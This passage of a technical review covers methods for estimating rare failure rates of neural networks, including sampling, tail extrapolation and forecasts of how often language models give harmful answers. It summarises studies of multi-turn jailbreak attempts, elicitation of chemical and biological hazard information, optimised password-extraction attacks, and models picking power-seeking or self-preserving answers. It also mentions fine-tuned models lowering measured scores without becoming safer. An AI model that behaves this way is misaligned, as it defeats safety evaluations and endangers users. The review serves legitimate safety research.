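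### SCARCE and direct sampling

The most recent comparison with direct sampling discussed here is the digit experiment by Wang and colleagues (2026). Their method, SCARCE, is a form of splitting that learns its score from examples. A separate network, the encoder, converts each noisy image into a short list of numbers, and a formula they call a ruler measures how close this list is to the lists for known failures. The levels, copies and Markov chains work as in ordinary subset simulation.

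On 100 images, they compared the best five of 13 rulers with a traditional version of subset simulation, using the direct samples described earlier as the reference:

| Method | Mean failure probability | Mean absolute error | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 4.03 × 10⁻³ | reference | 1,000,000 |
| SCARCE, five rulers | 4.02 to 4.03 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 661,000 to 715,000 |
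| Traditional subset simulation | 9.64 × 10⁻³ | 5.7 × 10⁻³ | 447,000 |

SCARCE's error is 400 to 500 times smaller than the traditional method's. But Wang and colleagues attribute the traditional method's error to a badly set threshold, which made it register failures too easily. The method's settings came from an earlier study of a different problem. Well-tuned splitting would be harder to beat, since Webb and colleagues found that it agreed closely with direct sampling on the same kind of image.

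The failures were also too common to show what a rare-event sampler can do. At a rate of 4 × 10⁻³, direct sampling reaches a 10% standard error with about 25,000 draws, far fewer than SCARCE used. The reference, a million direct draws, is too small to check estimates for much rarer failures. Wang and colleagues count 20 to 37 false positives for the five rulers. These are apparently images where SCARCE reported failures and direct sampling found none. Some of SCARCE's reports may be correct, because an image with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁷ would produce no failures in a million draws about 90% of the time.

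The agreement is also surprisingly close. The traditional method had 70 false positives, so on this reading at least 70 of the 100 images had no failures in the reference. If the other 30 had equal failure rates, sampling error in the reference alone would cause a mean absolute error of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, more than twice SCARCE's best result. A few images may account for most of the failures, which would reduce this figure. Alternatively, the estimates and the reference may share data, because the million draws per image also generated the data set for the experiment.

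Wang and colleagues also prove that, with 95% probability, the estimate is at most 20 times the true value. The proof assumes that the estimated fraction at each level is not too high on average. The guarantee does not limit underestimates, such as those that occur when a sampler misses a failure region.

### Sampling rare failures of language models

In the second half of their study, Wang and colleagues applied SCARCE to attempts to make a language model break its safety rules. One model rewrote harmful requests over 20 turns, a second answered them, and a third judged whether each answer was unsafe. The data set contained 40,320 exchanges based on 2,016 requests, about half of them harmless. A multiplier represented the share of users who attack the model, such as the one in a thousand mentioned earlier.

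This test does not require a rare-event sampler, because the attacks succeed often enough to count and an analyst can multiply their success rate by the share of attackers. Wang and colleagues calculated their reference values this way, so the experiment tests whether SCARCE can recover a known product, not whether it can find failures that direct sampling would miss. Wu and Hilton's token experiment, which reached much lower probabilities, is a better model for such tests.

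The experiment does show how a sampler can converge to a wrong answer. One of the five best rulers for digits had an average error of 56.6% on the language model. With that ruler, the estimate stayed at about 0.7 times the reference value as the sample size rose from 20,000 to 500,000.

A change of attack caused a similar error. SCARCE estimates how often the score exceeds a threshold, then multiplies the result by a correction factor. The factor is the share of high-scoring exchanges that are real violations, divided by the share of real violations that score highly. Wang and colleagues calculated it for one type of attack and applied it to another, where the target probability was 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. With 200,000 samples, the estimate was 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. Scaling their published interval by the same factor gives about 4.0 to 5.0 × 10⁻⁶, which excludes the target. After they recalculated the factor from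 labelled examples of the new attack, the estimate rose to 8.1 × 10⁻⁶, with an interval of 7.2 to 9.0 × 10⁻⁶.

### When a sampler and an extrapolation agree

A sampler is a useful check when it would go wrong for different reasons from the extrapolation. Splitting doesn't assume an exponent, so a run with long enough chains would reveal asymptotic sampling's underestimate for the corner of three conditions. Importance sampling around the nearest failure would also reveal the 1,700-fold underestimate caused by the thousand distant half-spaces, because they contribute very little to the failure probability at nominal noise.

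Extrapolation can also reveal a sampler's mistakes. Its failure counts come from independent draws, so slow-mixing Markov chains cannot affect them. If splitting gives 10⁻²⁰ and extrapolation gives 3 × 10⁻⁷, the analyst should lengthen the chains before trusting either estimate. The comparison can miss smaller errors. The three-coefficient fit for the half-space at d = 5 had an interval extending a factor of 21 in each direction, so a sampler estimate that was ten times too low would still be consistent with it.

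On the earlier network, whose failures lie in a half-space and a narrow corridor, several methods can agree on an estimate that misses the corridor, the main cause of nominal failures. How well splitting works depends on the score. Suppose the score is the higher of two values: minus the distance to the half-space, and minus twenty times the largest violation of any of the corridor's conditions. The score then rises gradually towards the half-space but stays very low near the corridor until a perturbation is almost inside it.

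A tenth of nominal draws pass the first level, but only about one in 17,000 of those passes because it is near the corridor. A run with 1,000 samples and short chains would almost always have no samples near the corridor after this level, so it would measure only the half-space. A gradient attack on the same score would also start towards the half-space instead of the corridor, because the half-space's value is higher at the clean image. If the score rose equally steeply towards both regions, nearly all the survivors of the first level would be near the corridor, and splitting would find it easily.

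| Method | Source of the failures | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic sampling from s = 2 and s = 3 | Enlarged noise | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Staged noise reduction from s = 3 | Enlarged noise | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Splitting with the uneven score | Nominal draws with high scores | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Importance sampling around the half-space | Gradient attack | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Importance sampling around both regions | Exact search | 9.25 × 10⁻⁸ |

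Only the last estimate is right, although the first four agree with each other. Staged noise reduction adds the least independent evidence here because it starts from the same kind of failures as the extrapolation, and almost none of those are in the corridor. Centring half the draws on each region would produce about 17 failures in the corridor in a million runs, compared with an average of 0.09 from direct sampling.

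The sampler and the extrapolation are less likely to share a mistake if the sampler starts from points that the enlarged noise did not produce. These points can come from separate attacks on every wrong class or from failures found on similar images. The analyst should also repeat the sampler with longer chains and keep any run that gives an unusually high estimate. If an unbiased sampler misses the main failure region in 98% of its runs, the other 2% must average about fifty times the true probability. Discarding those runs as outliers would remove the only evidence of that region.

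## Extrapolating from the failure score or the number of queries

In high dimensions, enlarged noise tests the network on perturbations longer than almost any it will encounter in use. An analyst can avoid this by keeping the noise at its nominal level and relaxing the definition of failure. For a classifier, the analyst records the margin on every draw. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, which equals the earlier failure score with its sign reversed. Even if no draw fails, some margins are closer to zero than others, and the analyst can extrapolate the tail of their distribution to zero.

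### Moving the threshold

Naess, Leira and Batsevych (2009), in *System reliability analysis by enhanced Monte Carlo simulation*, developed this idea for structures. As Qin and colleagues describe it, the method lowers every margin M by an amount that depends on a factor λ between 0 and 1:

M(λ) = M − (1 − λ)E[M],

where E[M] is the average margin. A draw counts as a failure at λ if M(λ) is below zero, and at λ = 1 this is the original definition. The share of such draws, P_λ, then follows the formula

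P_λ ≈ q exp(−a(λ − b)^c).

The analyst fits the four coefficients by least squares on the logarithm of P_λ, then sets λ = 1. These coefficients are unrelated to those in the scaled-sigma formula. Rashki and colleagues explain that the formula fitted here assumes extreme values follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard limiting distributions for the largest value in a large sample.

The same set of draws works for every threshold, whereas noise scaling needs new draws at each noise level. Qin and colleagues report that the method worked convincingly in four engineering applications, though they also constructed the example described earlier, in which its estimate was 271 times too high. In *Reliability Analysis of Large Structural Systems*, the same three engineers applied it to a structure with several thousand possible failure conditions.

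For a linear classifier with two classes, threshold scaling and noise scaling are equivalent. The margin is normally distributed, and P_λ = Φ(−dλ), which equals the failure rate at noise scale s = 1/λ. The two methods differ only when the boundary or the output is not linear.

### An example with invented margins

In a hypothetical example, the margin under nominal noise is normally distributed with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. A failure requires the margin to fall five standard deviations below its mean, so P(1) is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, the same as for the half-space at d = 5.

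| Margin below | λ | Expected draws out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4 | 2,275 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 621 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 135 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 23 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.03 |

Passing the curve through the exact rates in the first four rows gives q = 0.67, a = 9.6, b = −0.22 and c = 2.15. The resulting estimate of P(1) is 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, only 1% too low. But with four free coefficients, sampling error is a serious problem. If the rate for margins below 3 came out 5% too high, the estimate would double. A count of 23 has a relative standard error of 21%, and reducing that to 5% takes about 1.7 million draws.

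Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, offers a tail with fewer coefficients. *On Tail Decay Rate Estimation of Loss Function Distributions* (2023) credits the underlying theorem to Pickands (1975) and to Balkema and de Haan (1974). For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values pass a sufficiently extreme threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. For a threshold u on the margin, this gives

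P(1) ≈ P(M < u) × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ sets its shape. A positive ξ gives a heavy tail, and at ξ = 0 the second factor becomes exp(−u/σ). If ξ is negative, the tail ends σ/|ξ| below the threshold. The estimate is exactly zero if that endpoint is above a margin of zero.

With u = 5, the expected number of margins to fit is 621. Their average distance below the threshold is 0.645, and three values of ξ with that average give very different answers:

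| Shape ξ | Estimate of P(1) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.4 |
| −0.085 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.36 |
| −0.15 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row also matches the variance of the margins, so it is the natural choice. But with 621 margins, the standard error of ξ is about 0.04, so a 95% interval includes both values at which failure is impossible and values close to that of the exponential tail in the first row.

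Moving the threshold closer to zero makes the approximation more accurate but leaves fewer margins to fit. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026), which fits this tail to a classifier's scores, notes that the theorem guarantees that a suitable number of scores exists, but that choosing it in practice is not straightforward. The paper also assumes that ξ is not positive, because a heavy tail could make its decision threshold too strict to be useful. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) proposes an estimator that always gives a negative ξ. Requiring ξ to be negative would be risky for failure margins, because a negative ξ can produce an estimate of zero when failures are possible.

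### Near-failures that do not lead to failures

Noise scaling assumes that the failure rate changes regularly with the size of the perturbation. Tail fitting assumes that near-failures resemble failures, so that draws with a margin of 3 show how the margin approaches zero. Tail fitting also needs a graded output, and its estimate can depend on the form of that output.

For two classes, the usual conversion of outputs to probabilities turns a margin m into a probability gap of tanh(m/2). In the example above, a typical gap is 0.9999. Half that gap corresponds to a margin of 1.1, and fewer than one draw in 200,000 falls below that margin. An analyst who applied threshold scaling to probability gaps would therefore find almost no draws at λ = 0.5, while the original margins give 621 out of 100,000 for the same network.

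An abrupt change of output can make tail fitting fail completely. For the earlier network with a half-space and a narrow corridor, the uneven score from the discussion of splitting barely changes until a perturbation is almost inside the corridor. Out of 100,000 nominal draws, about 135 score within 3 units of failure, and on average only 0.16 of those are near the corridor. The fitted tail therefore describes the half-space and gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹ instead of the true 9.25 × 10⁻⁸, which is about as wrong as the estimate from enlarged noise.

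The same number of draws would reveal the corridor if the score rose as gradually towards it as towards the half-space. About 542 draws would come within 1 unit of failure, 114 within 0.75 and 14 within 0.5. A quadratic curve through the logarithms of the exact rates gives 3.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is four times too high but still far better than an estimate that misses the corridor.

### From noise to queries

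Text has no obvious noise scale. An analyst can double the standard deviation of pixel noise, but there is no standard way to make a random change to a question twice as large. Small changes in wording can also have very large effects. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often language models give harmful answers to particular questions. For one question, the probability that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, but for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings it was 0.28.

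Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate over the number of queries, not over noise. They assume that the queries in testing and in use come from the same distribution. A larger deployment then does not make each query more dangerous, but it includes rarer ones. The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This is often small but not zero, even for a query that the model almost always refuses. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

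ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ is a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(ln n + b)/a. This uses the exponential tail from the margin example but reverses the calculation to find the score for a given probability. In structural engineering, Ramu, Kim and Haftka similarly extrapolated a measure of safety margin to much lower failure probabilities in *Inverse Measure Estimation for High Reliability Using Low-Number Monte Carlo Simulations*.

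On a log-log plot of −ln p against the number of queries, the forecast is a straight line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. If the line continues, one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability above about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has one above about 1.7%.

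### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models would reveal how to make or handle 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results on separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes a single run of the model per query.

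They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The table gives the average absolute error in orders of magnitude:

| Forecast quantity | Ten highest scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in deployment | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

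The second row is the closest to a failure probability in the earlier sense. A query counts as a failure if its elicitation probability is above a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9. Here they measured the probability of a key word after the model had begun the harmful answer, because the probability of the whole answer was usually too small. An error of 0.8 corresponds to about a factor of six.

More data helped only when the tail had a suitable shape. In estimates of the highest elicitation probability, increasing the evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the ten-score method's typical error from a factor of about 100 to about 22. In estimates of the share of queries, the same increase raised the error of the method that uses all the scores from a factor of about 2,000 to about 10,000. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

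A smaller test used counts of harmful answers among repeated samples from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the calculated probability of one fixed answer. Extrapolation had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming the worst deployment query would be no worse than the worst evaluation query. But with only 100 to 500 answers per query, the test could not measure very small probabilities.

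They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts (a developer's instructions to the model). The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude. The average absolute error in the probability was 0.05, which suggests that the highest probabilities of these answers were typically tens of per cent. Errors of several orders of magnitude are hardly possible in that range.

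### What the forecasts assume

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast is sensitive to the choice of evaluation queries because it uses ten scores, and that an evaluation set may be too small to reach the extreme tail. They did not test changes in the kinds of queries users send, although attackers may adapt to the model. They also leave uncertainty estimates to future work. They expect a Gumbel tail partly by analogy with how a language model's errors fall during training, which is weaker support than the geometry behind the noise-scaling formulas.

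*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts labelled toxic in a public data set. The behaviour tested was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, whereas Jones and colleagues had found underestimates only 34% of the time.

Their analysis explains how the forecast can be too high or too low. The fit assigns a share of i/(m + 1) to the i-th highest of m scores. This is correct on average for the share but not for its logarithm, and with ten scores the discrepancy pushes the forecast upward. A tail that falls faster than an exponential also makes the forecast too high, as in the first row of the invented-margin table, while one that falls more slowly makes it too low. Random error remains even when the tail is exactly exponential, and a larger evaluation set does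 not remove it if the fit still uses only ten scores and the deployment set grows in proportion.

The remaining source of error is a rare kind of query that the evaluation set lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a model that had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the model. An evaluation sample of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the sample contained none, its ten highest scores came from ordinary attempts and carried little information about the optimised ones. As with the corridor, no curve fitted to the ordinary scores can reveal these prompts.

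Better elicitation probabilities do not solve this problem. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer instead of one fixed answer, which removes one weakness of the earlier study. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to predict the highest risk in the other 70%, and reported that the predictions were reliable. But the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, so the test involved little extrapolation. The random split also put rewordings of the same 309 questions in both sets, so the second set was unlikely to contain a kind of question missing from the first.

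Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned models so that the straight line predicted their highest scores more accurately, which reduced the squared error on new tasks by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. They warn that a model trained this way may get lower measured scores without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. In one version of the password experiment, they checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each model. The original model revealed the password in 388 of its replies, and the fine-tuned model in none.
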